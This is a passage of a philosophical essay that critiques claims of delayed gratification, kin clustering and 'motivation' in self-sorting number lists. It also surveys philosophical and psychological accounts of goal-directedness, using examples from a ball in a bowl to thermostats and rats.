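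The individual numbers don't delay gratification. Under the bubble-sort rule, a number moves based only on whether it is in order with its neighbour, and when 4 and 1 swap, that pair is in order immediately. The fall is in the score of the whole list. If anything delays gratification here, it has to be the whole list, which has no rule for choosing swaps.

### A control for the sorting lists

Making 2 and 3 immovable in the earlier list 2, 4, 1, 3 reproduces the cuttlefish control. The later gains came from swapping 1 with 2 and 4 with 3. Neither swap is now possible, so the larger reward can't be reached, as in the control. A system that accepts a loss for the sake of a later gain should therefore leave 4 and 1 in place and keep its score of 75%.

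Under both bubble sort and insertion sort, 4 and 1 swap anyway. The list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and stays there, at 50%. Both algorithms make this swap, which lowers the score, whether or not it can lead to a gain. If the animals tested by Schnell's team had likewise waited when there was nothing to gain, that would have shown that they had only learned to wait.

Zhang and colleagues do have their own control, which compares runs with different numbers of frozen cells. This resembles testing an animal with and without a fence, and is a sensible way to look for detours. To look for delayed gratification, they would have had to vary whether the later gain was available and check whether the fall still occurred.

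The sorting rules could not use the information that 2 and 3 are stuck even if it were available, because nothing that 4 and 1 do depends on whether a later swap will succeed. This limits the objection that the comparison is unfair because the cuttlefish had learned what a square meant, while the sorting rules had no equivalent information. The objection is right that training matters for animals, since even a very patient one would wait in vain for a shrimp if nobody had taught it the symbols, and its failure in the control would be little evidence about its self-control.

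### A definition for minimal systems

Zhang and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to have found what Mischel studied. They give their own definition of delayed gratification, which doesn't mention a choice between rewards, and illustrate it with Romeo rather than the child. Their minimal sense of "goal" involves no conscious purpose. They also hold that the capacities of animals with brains grew out of simpler ones, so they would expect the simplest cases to lack much of what a child has.

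Scientists often borrow words in this way. We say a computer has memory because it stores and retrieves information, as a person does, without implying that it has feelings about the past. If "delayed gratification" means that a score falls and then rises by more than it fell, both the sorting lists and the ball show it.

The order of events, a loss followed by a larger gain, carries over from psychology, but the rejected alternative and the dependence of waiting on the expected reward do not. Yet the paper's definition says that a system moves away from its goal "in order to achieve gains later", which suggests that the later gain is the reason for the earlier loss. In the cuttlefish experiment, the control provides evidence that the later gain is the reason for waiting. But with 2 and 3 frozen, the loss happens without the gain, so the gain can't be the reason for it.

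This affects what we can infer about intelligence from the result. Zhang and colleagues introduce delayed gratification as "an important aspect of intelligence", and psychologists have linked the two. *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of birds in the crow family, cites research in which chimpanzees with more self-control did better on other tests and children who resisted temptation for longer got higher academic scores. Those findings concern subjects that could have taken the smaller reward, so they give us no reason to expect other signs of intelligence from a list whose score temporarily falls as it improves overall.

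The psychologists' conditions do not require a brain. A short program could meet them by searching three swaps ahead and stopping whenever nothing within that range would beat its present sortedness. Given 2, 4, 1, 3, it would find the route to 100% and follow it, even though sortedness would fall at first. With 2 and 3 frozen, it would find nothing better than its present 75% and stop. It could therefore take the smaller reward, and would do so exactly when the larger one was out of reach.

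It would need access to the whole list, but in this small case even a decentralised version seems possible. The 4 is next to the 2 and the 1 is next to the 3, so between them they could detect that both outer numbers are stuck. This would require a rule that lets numbers detect a frozen neighbour and pass that information on, which the published rules don't include.

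## What do words such as "wants" and "prefers" add?

In the runs discussed so far, the programmer wanted ascending order and the list supposedly did too, so it is hard to tell whose goal it was. Zhang and colleagues also report a behaviour no programmer asked for. When the numbers in a list follow two different sorting rules, those with the same rule cluster for a while and then separate again, although this does nothing to sort the list. In *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute, Levin calls the clustering a side quest and speaks of "novel motivations" in simple algorithms. We can check what such words add to a plain account of how the numbers move.

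### Measuring the clusters

Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random and called a number's rule its algotype. None of the rules takes a number's own algotype or a neighbour's as input. To measure clustering, they counted the numbers that follow the same rule as the number before them and divided by the length of the list. With two rules in equal shares, this aggregation value starts at about 0.5, because a neighbour is as likely to follow one rule as the other. During sorting it rises, then falls back to about 0.5, because the finished list is in numerical order and a number's rule is unrelated to its value.

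| Rules in the list | Peak with two rules | Peak in the control | Difference | When the mixed lists peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 19% |

In the control, both groups followed the same rule and differed only in their labels, so no difference in behaviour could separate them. The control peaks were still well above 0.5.

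This happens because a peak is the highest point of a curve that moves up and down by chance. If you toss 100 coins, about 50 land heads. The best of ten such rounds has about 58 heads on average, and the best of fifty has about 61. A list of 100 numbers has 99 neighbouring pairs, and when the labels are random, each pair matches about as often as a coin lands heads. Swapping two neighbours changes at most two of those pairs, so successive values are not independent, but over thousands of swaps the curve has many chances to reach an unusual high.

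The evidence for clustering is therefore the gap of 0.04 to 0.12 between the mixed lists and their controls. Comparing 0.72 with 0.5 would make the clustering of bubble and selection sort look about three times as large as it is. The gaps seem real. The control peaks had a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05 over 100 runs, and if the mixed runs varied about as much, even a gap of 0.04 would be far too large to be due to chance.

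A figure caption in the same paper gives 60% for the mixed peaks and a steady value of about 50% for the control. The researchers probably averaged the runs before looking for the peak, which would cancel the random highs because they come at different moments in different runs. For lists that mix all three rules, Zhang and colleagues report a starting value of 0.5 and a peak of 0.62, but a random mix of three equally common rules should start at about a third.

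### Fast numbers and slow numbers

Suppose half the children at a school cycle there and half walk. The cyclists arrive first, so for a while the playground is full of cyclists, even if none of them cares how the others travel. Once everyone has arrived and sat down in alphabetical order, the two groups are mixed.

Zhang and colleagues' first explanation of the clustering is very similar. Numbers moved by the more efficient rule reach their places early and end up next to each other. The slower numbers then split these clusters as they move into their own places.

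A list of six numbers can show this. The odd numbers follow selection sort, which can jump to a distant position, and the even numbers follow bubble sort, which moves one place at a time. Two neighbours match if both are odd or both are even. This is one possible run, in which 5 happens to act late.

| List | Latest swap | Matching neighbours, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 | none | 0 |
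| 3, 6, 4, 1, 2, 5 | 3 and 6 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 2, 5 | 3 and 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2, 6, 5 | 6 and 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 4 and 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 and 5 | 0 |

The 1 and the 3 move directly to the left end, where they are next to each other. The 2 belongs between them but can move only one place at a time, and it separates them when it arrives. Every swap follows from comparing two values.

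To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues used lists of 100 with ten different values, each appearing ten times. Sorting such a list doesn't have to break up every cluster, because a 5 that follows one rule can stand on either side of a 5 that follows the other. When selection sort was mixed with another algorithm, the aggregation value rose and stayed up, ending at 0.65 with bubble sort and 0.70 with insertion sort. When bubble sort was mixed with insertion sort, which needs about the same number of swaps, the value peaked only 13% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that efficiency can explain the clustering.

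They also write that both final values were higher than the peaks without repeated numbers. Their figures support this for selection and insertion (0.70 against 0.69) but not for bubble and selection (0.65 against 0.72). This discrepancy matters little, because the explanation depends on the clusters lasting rather than growing.

A better objection is that bubble-sort and insertion-sort numbers also cluster slightly when every number is different, although the two algorithms are equally efficient. That efficiency is measured in swaps, which may hide a difference in timing. Bubble-sort numbers can start moving at once, while an insertion-sort number has to wait until everything to its left is in order, so the two kinds may reach their places at different times even if they make the same number of swaps.

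This suggests a further test in which every number follows bubble sort, but half of them act only half as often. If timing produces the clusters, the two halves should separate even though they follow the same rule. Zhang and colleagues' control gave the two groups different labels but the same speed, so it could not show this.

### How the clusters acquired motives

Zhang and colleagues give this mechanical explanation in their results section. In their discussion, they describe the same clusters as a tendency of numbers to prefer associating with their "kin", and they look forward to studying "emergent goals" in collective systems. The language became stronger outside the paper. The notes for the discussion between Friston and colleagues list "clustering, teleology, and hidden goals" among its subjects. Levin's discussion with the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, *Mark Solms and Michael Levin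 discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, has a chapter called "Emergent algotype kin clustering". The Levin Lab's *Publications* page lists a November 2025 Forbes article headlined "Study Reveals Hidden Agency In Algorithms With Implications For AI".

In his talk, Levin defines motivations as "large-scale causes of behavior across systems". This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning and might cover a difference in speed between two sorting rules. But he also asks where novel motivations come from in algorithms and in living things that never evolved for their present form. He finds design and natural selection insufficient as explanations, and proposes that such patterns come from a structured space of mathematical forms, which he compares to Plato's. He says that this model is unconventional and that his collaborators may not endorse it.

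For the sorting lists, at least, the question of where the motivation comes from seems to arise from the word "motivation". If numbers with a faster rule collect at one end because they get there first, that explains the clusters. Calling the clusters a motivation makes that explanation look incomplete, because people's motivations usually come from somewhere.

"Side quest" can also mislead, because a side quest in a video game takes time away from the main story. Lists that mixed bubble and insertion sort still took the fewest neighbour swaps possible, so they made no extra swaps to form clusters. The mixes with selection sort also took fewer swaps than their slower rule did alone. Levin may regard this as support for his view, since he calls mathematical patterns that organisms exploit "free lunches". He also says that clustering fills the "empty spaces" left by what the algorithm has to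 do. But a sorting rule required every swap in these lists. The rules leave open only which number acts next, and none of them makes that depend on finding similar neighbours.

### Hall's criticism

In *Ep 259* of his podcast ToKCast, Hall (2026) responds to Levin's interview with Tim Ferriss (tim.blog, 2026) and accuses Levin of a "bait and switch". In his written summary, Hall calls Levin's work on worms that regrow their heads very interesting, but he puts "research" in quotation marks when he turns to the sorting study. He objects to the claim that well-known algorithms show very unusual behaviour that nobody had noticed because "no one ever bothered to look".

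The summary does not give the argument in detail. vladiim, who wrote after hearing the episode, takes the switch to be from the textbook algorithm to many individual agents, which will "of course" separate if their local strategies differ. This account may not match Hall's.

The criticism does not fit the paper if it is meant as an accusation of concealment, since Zhang and colleagues announce the change in their abstract and explain why they made it. It fits Levin's talk better. He introduces the study there as one of bubble sort and selection sort, "just a few lines of code", and moves on to the clustering without mentioning that every number now has its own rule. Clustering by algotype needs at least two rules at work in the same list, which the textbook algorithms never have, so there were no such clusters to notice in ordinary bubble sort.

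However, the "of course" goes too far. To predict that selection and insertion sort separate about three times as much as bubble and insertion sort do, we need to know what the rules are and when a number can move under each, not just that agents with different rules will separate.

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of separation among agents in 1971. In his model, agents of two kinds move house if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind, and even a mild requirement can produce strongly separated neighbourhoods. We can reasonably say that Schelling's agents prefer neighbours like themselves, because their rule has them check for this and move if the check fails. The sorting numbers also separate by kind, but their rules include no such check. Saying that both populations "prefer their own kind" would therefore wrongly suggest that they work alike.

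### Two sentences in neutral words

If "wants" and "prefers" add something, we should lose something, such as a prediction, when we remove them. We can test this on two of Zhang and colleagues' claims.

They write that during sorting, cells with the same rule "act as though they have a strong affinity for each other". A neutral version would be "Partway through sorting, neighbouring numbers follow the same rule more often than in the control."

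Affinity is only a name for this pattern, because none of the written rules makes a number move or stay according to the rule its neighbour follows. If we keep all the values in place and change only the neighbours' algotypes, a number's next move is the same as before. The neutral version removes the false expectation that numbers respond to others with the same algotype.

The neutral version also allows for the speed explanation, which leads to new predictions. Clusters should grow as the difference in speed grows, and two groups with the same rule should cluster if one is slowed down. An affinity between numbers with the same rule would give no reason to expect either result.

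The difference could matter in biology. Zhang and colleagues predict that if researchers mix stem cells from different species in one flatworm, the animal will develop islands of tissue, each with the identity of one parent species, even without special adhesion molecules. If the cells had an affinity for kin, we would expect the islands to last. Under the speed explanation, the islands should be temporary where every cell has exactly one correct place, and should last only where cells of the two species can stand in for each other.

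The other sentence concerns the lists with repeated numbers. Zhang and colleagues take them to show that emergent behaviours can "aim for a specific parameter value", for example an aggregation value of 0.69. A neutral version would be "In lists mixing bubble and selection sort, the aggregation value reached a maximum of 0.69."

The neutral sentence does seem to lose something here. If a system aims for 0.69, we expect it to return to that value after we push it higher or lower, and the neutral sentence doesn't imply this. We can check that expectation with a list that contains repeated numbers and is already in order. Arranging the algotypes so that the rules alternate all the way along makes the aggregation value zero, while grouping equal numbers by rule makes it about 0.9. The written rules don't move any number in either list, so one stays at zero and the other at about 0.9.

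A defender could reply that the aim operates only during sorting. The published runs do not test this narrower claim, because they all began with algotypes in random order. Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues write of properties that such novel behaviours "actively seek to maximize". A system that seeks the greatest possible clustering differs from one that aims for 0.69, and anyone working out what "aim" predicts would have to choose between them.

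Other uses of this vocabulary are harmless because we can replace the word with the rule it describes, which we can't do for "preferring kin". When Zhang and colleagues write that cells have preferences about the ordering between them and their neighbours, "preference" is short for a comparison that the rule contains.

### Why the words come so easily

Levin says in his talk that any behavioural scientist who saw the sorting results without knowing their source would recognise delayed gratification. He may be right, but people also see motives in simple moving shapes. In a 1944 study, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around, in and out of a rectangle with an opening. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and many told a story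 in which the larger triangle bullies the other two shapes.

The viewers were sensible to see a story, since Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements and a story was a good way to remember them. But their confidence is not evidence of whether triangles have motives. Likewise, a behavioural scientist who recognises delayed gratification on a graph has recognised only the shape of a curve. Finding out what produced it takes further experiments, such as the one with the cuttlefish and the door that never opened.

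In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. Someone who calls a routine UNDERSTAND can easily come to believe that the program understands. McDermott advised giving the routine a name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that the program understands.

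Suppose Zhang and colleagues had likewise called the delayed-gratification index in their sorting paper "G0034" and reported that G0034 rose as they added frozen cells. Readers would have asked what G0034 measures and why it isn't zero when nothing is in the way. The original name gives readers the impression that they already know what the index measures, and makes them less likely to ask why it isn't zero. "Aggregation value" does much better on McDermott's test, because it names what the researchers counted.

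Biologists have an older rule of caution from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn: the dog used to put its head through the railings in various places, and one day it lifted the latch by accident. A visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches, but Morgan had evidence for the simpler explanation, beyond its simplicity. He later made clear that his rule, now called Morgan's canon, does not rule out a higher faculty when there is separate evidence for it.

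We can read the sorting lists' rules and replay every swap, so we are in Morgan's position rather than the visitor's. Even someone who rejects Morgan's canon as a general policy can accept the speed explanation on that evidence.

John Kennedy, who studied insect behaviour, thought such caution was hard to keep up. In *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992), he argued that scientists who reject anthropomorphism in principle still slip into it, because words such as "searching" describe a behaviour by its apparent purpose, which is then easily mistaken for its cause. Researchers may then stop looking for the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues wrote of affinity but still proposed and tested a mechanical explanation. The risk is greater for people who hear only about hidden goals.

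### The opposite mistake

Refusing to use mental words can also be a mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance any likeness between human and animal minds. He argued that if a chimpanzee and a human behave alike in the same circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes are at work in both, because the two species are closely related. His argument is good for chimpanzees, but it depends on common ancestry, which people and sorting algorithms do not share.

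Scientists often assume that an animal lacks a human characteristic until they have evidence that it has it. This guards against wrongly attributing the characteristic to the animal more than against wrongly denying it, an error that the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call "anthropectomy". In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), they see no good general reason to be so much more careful about the first error than the second.

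Levin's own defence largely compares the consequences of overestimating agency with those of underestimating it. Zhang and colleagues argue that Morgan's canon is not a sufficient guide, because an engineer who treats a capable system as a dumb machine may predict and control it badly. They accept that overestimating agency wastes effort, but argue that underestimating it means missing opportunities in engineering and medicine and may lead to serious ethical failures. They therefore say we should try to get our estimates "correct, not just low".

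This argument is strong where the mechanism is unknown. A doctor who wants to regrow a limb can't calculate what millions of cells will do, and may make progress by asking what the tissue is trying to build. The argument is much weaker for a sorting list. Anyone can run the program to see what happens, so we don't miss a treatment or even a prediction if we decline to say that the number 4 prefers to be near other numbers that follow bubble sort.

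The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* include the objection that Levin's examples are "just complexity and emergence". In the Oxford talk, Levin agrees that complexity and reliability are easy to produce and not enough to justify the language of agency. He uses that language for embryos because they still reach the right form after being cut up or rearranged. By this standard, we should disturb the clusters and see whether they recover before we call clustering a goal.

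Levin also proposes that we rank systems by which tools work on them. We can change some only by rewiring them, and others by adjusting a set point, by using rewards and punishments, or by giving them reasons. We can change the clustering in a sorting list by changing the rules, their speeds or the values in the list. Rewards would have no effect, because a number's rule stays the same whatever happens to it. Levin's ranking therefore doesn't support using "motivation" here in the sense we use for a dog.

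### Which experiments came from the vocabulary?

The best defence of these words may be that they give researchers ideas. Levin describes how his group found that xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells, were using genes normally related to hearing, and wondered whether they could hear. The question may have been loose, but it led to an experiment that could have failed. The group put a speaker under the dish and turned on the sound, and the xenobots' behaviour changed.

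In the sorting study, Zhang and colleagues say they took the idea of mixing two rules in one list from chimeras, which are animals whose bodies contain cells of different kinds. A researcher could draw that analogy without supposing that any number wants anything.

Zhang and colleagues introduce the lists with repeated numbers as a test of the speed explanation, and then also use them to find out how high the "natural tendency" to cluster would go once sorting no longer worked against it. They could answer both questions with the same runs, so the language of tendencies wasn't necessary here, although it may have helped someone think of the design.

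The delayed-gratification index probably came from the psychological vocabulary. It is hard to see why anyone would divide a rise in sortedness by the fall before it without thinking of Romeo or the marshmallow test. The borrowed term led the researchers to a new measurement, but they did not adopt the control that psychologists use when they test delayed gratification.

Talk of goals seems to have been most useful in an experiment where two rules worked "at cross-purposes". One rule moved half the numbers towards ascending order, while another moved the other half towards descending order. All the mixes of rules began at about 50% sortedness, measured for ascending order.

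| Ascending rule | Descending rule | Final sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a battle. Bubble sort beat both of the others, and selection sort beat insertion sort. Thinking of the two groups as having opposed goals is a natural way to come up with the experiment, but we can't predict the winner from those goals. With equal numbers pulling in each direction, we might have guessed a draw. Efficiency wouldn't have been a reliable guide either, since selection sort needs the fewest swaps and still lost to bubble sort. The written rules do offer a clue to why insertion sort lost both times, because the order its numbers need before they can move must be rare when half the list is sorting the other way.

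Zhang and colleagues' remark about aiming for 0.69 suggests another experiment, which they do not report. An unsorted list with repeated numbers would have every bubble-sort number in the left half and every selection-sort number in the right half, so its aggregation value would start at 0.98. In another list, the two rules would alternate, so the value would start at zero. Both lists would be run many times with the numbers shuffled. If they ended with very different aggregation values, that would show that the lists were not aiming for 0.69 even while they were sorting. If both ended close to the value that randomly mixed lists reach, the claim would have passed a test that we would have had no reason to run if we had read only the neutral sentence.

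## What separates pursuing a goal from settling into an end state?

If you release a ball anywhere inside a smooth bowl, it rolls down, swings from side to side and comes to rest at the bottom. If you push it up the side, it rolls back. Hardly anyone thinks the ball is trying to reach the bottom, but it reaches the same place from many starting points and recovers from disturbances, and people often give exactly these reasons for saying that an animal is trying to get somewhere.

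A good definition of goal-directedness should therefore exclude the ball but still include, say, a bacterium that swims towards food. Many proposed definitions include too much, a fault that Lee and McShea (2020) call "overbreadth" in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Like the ball, a list of numbers that sorts itself reaches one final state from many starting points. We learn little by showing that the list satisfies a definition if the ball satisfies it too.

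### Correcting an error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They admit that this definition is vague. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, makes it more exact. Their example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that seeks its target. A gun doesn't qualify because it works just as well when fired at random.

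A ball rolling in a round bowl seems to have feedback too. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) restates negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing". The ball fits this wording because the higher it climbs, the more strongly the slope pushes it back.

Rosenblueth and colleagues don't discuss the ball, but they would exclude it for a different reason. They count behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, and the ball gets its energy from whoever lifted it. However, they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird rides on moving air. Their criterion would therefore deny purpose to a vulture gliding towards a carcass.

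"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also seems to contradict itself about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but it also classes some behaviour without feedback as purposeful, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast to correct its aim. Perhaps the claim is that a signal from the goal must guide the behaviour at some point, even if only before the snake moves. On that reading, a snake that misses because the frog jumped was still pursuing the frog.

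Taylor thought the definitions were far too loose. He observed that an object standing still among moving ones "behaves" under these definitions, and that two things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, if they have some mutual relation. By that standard, a ball at rest in a bowl has a definite correlation with the bowl. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

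In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis if sensors and controls were steering instead of a driver. The man is in the same danger either way. Taylor still saw a difference, because he thought purpose requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about.

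### Different routes to the same end

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite judged goal-directedness by the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal, rather than by its mechanism. A student gets to a lecture whether she starts from the dining hall or her room, and even if she stops to greet a friend. The wider the range, the better the case for calling her behaviour goal-directed. But this criterion also fits the ball, which reaches the bottom from every point on the rim, by a different route each time.

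In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff had tried to say more exactly what flexible behaviour involves, using an idea he called directive correlation. A goalkeeper saving a penalty illustrates it. The kick determines where the ball goes and, because the goalkeeper sees it, also influences where she dives. If the striker had kicked the other way, she would have dived the other way and still met the ball. Directive correlation requires that one earlier event affects both the circumstances and the response, and that the two match in a way that achieves the goal, here a save, across a range of such events.

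This describes the goalkeeper well, but it also describes the ball in the bowl. The point where we release the ball determines both where it is relative to the bottom and which way the slope pushes it, and the push always matches the position. A sorting list with no frozen cells also meets the condition. Its starting order determines both which numbers are out of place and which swaps occur, and the result is always ascending order.

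### Parts that could have varied separately

Following Sommerhoff, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring the variables involved in control to be independent of one another, meaning that the laws of physics alone would allow any combination of their values. His main example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. If there is too much water, the kidneys remove more of it. But blood can be too watery while the kidneys do nothing, as happens in some illnesses.

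Given gravity and the shape of the bowl, a ball's position on the slope fixes the force on it, so there is no connection between the two that we could break. A thermostat is more like the kidneys, because if we cut the wire to the heater, the room can get cold while the heater stays off.

Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and it is hard to state precisely. While the wire is connected, the heater's state follows from the temperature just as reliably as the force on the ball follows from its position. The variables are independent only if we imagine taking the system apart. So someone has to decide which connections come from how the system is organised and which come from the laws of nature.

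That decision is especially difficult for a computer program. In the sorting code, the programmer can reverse one comparison, and the numbers will sort themselves into descending order. The link between finding a pair in the wrong order and swapping it could easily have been different, so it seems to meet Nagel's requirement. But in a program that simulates a ball in a bowl, the link between position and force is also a line of code, and the programmer could make the ball roll uphill. The simulated ball would therefore count as goal-directed and the real ball would not, unless we treat the rules of a simulation as its laws of nature.

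Mayr had a simpler way to exclude the ball. He called processes that reach an end through natural laws alone "teleomatic", and kept "teleonomic" for those that a program guides. Nagel objected that this would also exclude a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel also thought Mayr's account covered too much, since the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to be directed at a goal.

### Goals that do not exist

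The salmon whose stream has dried up is an example of a problem that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. People also search for things that never existed, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, and no signal from the Grail can guide a knight. Nagel's account has a similar problem with impossible goals, as Douglas Ehring argued in 1984, because Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to make the adjustments that would achieve its goal.

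A defender of feedback can partly answer this by separating the goal from the source of the signal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a house with a broken boiler may never bring the room to that temperature. It compares a reading of the cold room with a stored setting, so it doesn't need a signal from a warm room that doesn't exist. The knight is harder to explain because he has no instrument showing how far he is from the Grail. He does have an idea of what he is seeking, which is why Okasha looks for an inner state that represents the goal.

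When a system stops short of its supposed goal, we can ask whether anything in it still registers the shortfall. If we stick a lump of clay to the side of the bowl and the ball comes to rest against it, nothing in the ball registers that it has not reached the bottom.

Whether a list that has stopped because of an immovable frozen cell is still pursuing a goal depends on which goal we mean. Under bubble sort, the check run by a number next to the frozen cell may still detect that the number is out of order with its neighbour, even though the two can't swap, but nothing detects that the list as a whole is out of order. Under selection sort, a number that can't move to its target position replaces that target with another and keeps no record of the original.

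Another reason to look inside a system, according to Okasha, is that its behaviour usually fits more than one goal. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees. We can test which temperature it controls by holding a candle under the sensor. The heater stays off and the room gets cold, which shows that the device controls the temperature at the sensor. Okasha accepts that such hypothetical cases may help, but he thinks it is better to appeal directly to what happens inside the system.

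### What the behaviour was selected for

On Larry Wright's account, a system does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about and the system does it because of that tendency. Bacteria swim towards nutrients partly because ancestors that did so got more food and left more descendants. A thermostat turns on the heater because its makers wanted a device that would keep rooms warm. Rolling takes the ball to the bottom, but that result isn't why the ball rolls.

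In 1976, Christopher Boorse gave a well-known counterexample to Wright's very similar definition of a function. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas. A scientist comes to mend it, but the gas knocks him out and the leak continues. The leak tends to release gas, and it is still there because it released gas, so by Wright's definition its function is to release gas. We can exclude the hose by requiring selection among competing alternatives, by nature or by a designer.

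History and experiment can also lead to different answers, as they do for the plankton. Someone predicting where the plankton will swim tomorrow should measure the light, not the danger from predators.

On Wright's account, ascending order is a goal of the sorting list but clustering isn't, because programmers chose the rules to produce order and nobody chose them to produce clustering. This matches what the programmer wanted, but it doesn't settle whether the list pursues order in any further sense, since a clock meets Wright's conditions for telling the time in the same way.

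### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

Lee and McShea stop looking for a definition and measure two properties that goal-directed systems usually have. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to find such a course from different starting distances. They calculate persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is how many of them go towards the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1.

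To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance and divide 1 by the slope of the best-fit line. Plasticity is 1 if starting one metre further away adds one metre to the path, and 0.5 if it adds two metres.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, turn in a random direction and swim straight again, with longer straight runs when the concentration is increasing. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves went towards the higher concentration. That is 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so persistence was only 0.04.

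The bacteria scored much higher on plasticity, at 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another. Lee and McShea chose the first line arbitrarily and counted only bacteria that reached the line during the recording. The difference shows how much the score can depend on where an observer places the goal.

They also asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 attempts, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and plasticity was 0.176. They warn against concluding that a person is less plastic than a bacterium, because the tasks were so different. They also claim that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, because they rate the bacteria low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the person the reverse. The experiments are weak evidence for this, again because the tasks were so different. A thought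 experiment supports the claim better. Someone who zigzags, getting slightly closer with almost every step, is persistent but takes a very long route.

If the bowl is full of syrup, the ball sinks slowly down the side without overshooting. Every move takes it towards the bottom, so its persistence is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Its path is as long as the starting distance along the side, so its plasticity is also 1. Both are perfect scores, far above those of the bacteria and the person.

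Lee and McShea can accept this result. They designed their measures to compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they say the measures can't show whether a system is goal-directed. But then a high score for a sorting list wouldn't show whether the list is goal-directed either.

Bubble sort with no frozen cells would get perfect scores if we measured distance in inversions, because every swap removes one. Its persistence would be lower if we measured distance by sortedness. In the run that started from 2, 4, 1, 3, one of the three swaps lowered sortedness. If chance means swapping a random pair of neighbours, and we average the chance level over the three steps, the same three swaps give a persistence of 1 for inversions and 0.4 for sortedness.

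Daniel McShea, one of the two authors, has also proposed that every goal-directed thing moves within a larger "field" that directs it, as the chemical gradient directs the bacteria and a wall directs someone feeling for a light switch in the dark. A bowl seems to direct a ball in the same way, so his proposal doesn't exclude the ball. But it does separate a single number from the whole list. The other numbers form a field around each number and direct its moves, but nothing around the list directs it towards order.

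### A reward that loses its value

Researchers who study animal minds reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from something like a desire and a belief, both of which Taylor also required. Okasha notes that these researchers use an insect flying towards light as an example of mere instinct, whereas Mayr and Nagel would count it as goal-directed.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed a test for each. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. To test for the desire, researchers make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. They then see whether it presses the lever less. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rat can't learn while pressing that it now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing is only a habit.

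To test whether a rat presses a lever because it believes pressing produces food, researchers change what the lever does. They may deliver the food whether or not the rat presses, or only after a different action. If the rat was acting on that belief, it should learn to behave differently.

Rats can pass both tests, but they don't always. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered had lost its value, while rats with much more practice kept pressing. Before that, nobody could have told from a single press whether it was a habit. Counting how reliably an animal, or a list, reaches a result also doesn't show whether it is pursuing that result as a goal.

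Okasha thinks the test for belief is too demanding, because an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new connection between an action and its reward. He suggests calling an animal's behaviour goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to explain without beliefs and desires. He admits that this test is vaguer. It also depends on how good we are at thinking of other explanations.

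A thermostat does surprisingly well on the test for desire. If we lower the setting, the heater stops as soon as the room is warm enough for the new setting. But if we redirect the heat outdoors, the thermostat keeps the heater on for as long as the room stays cold, because it cannot learn that the heater no longer warms the room.

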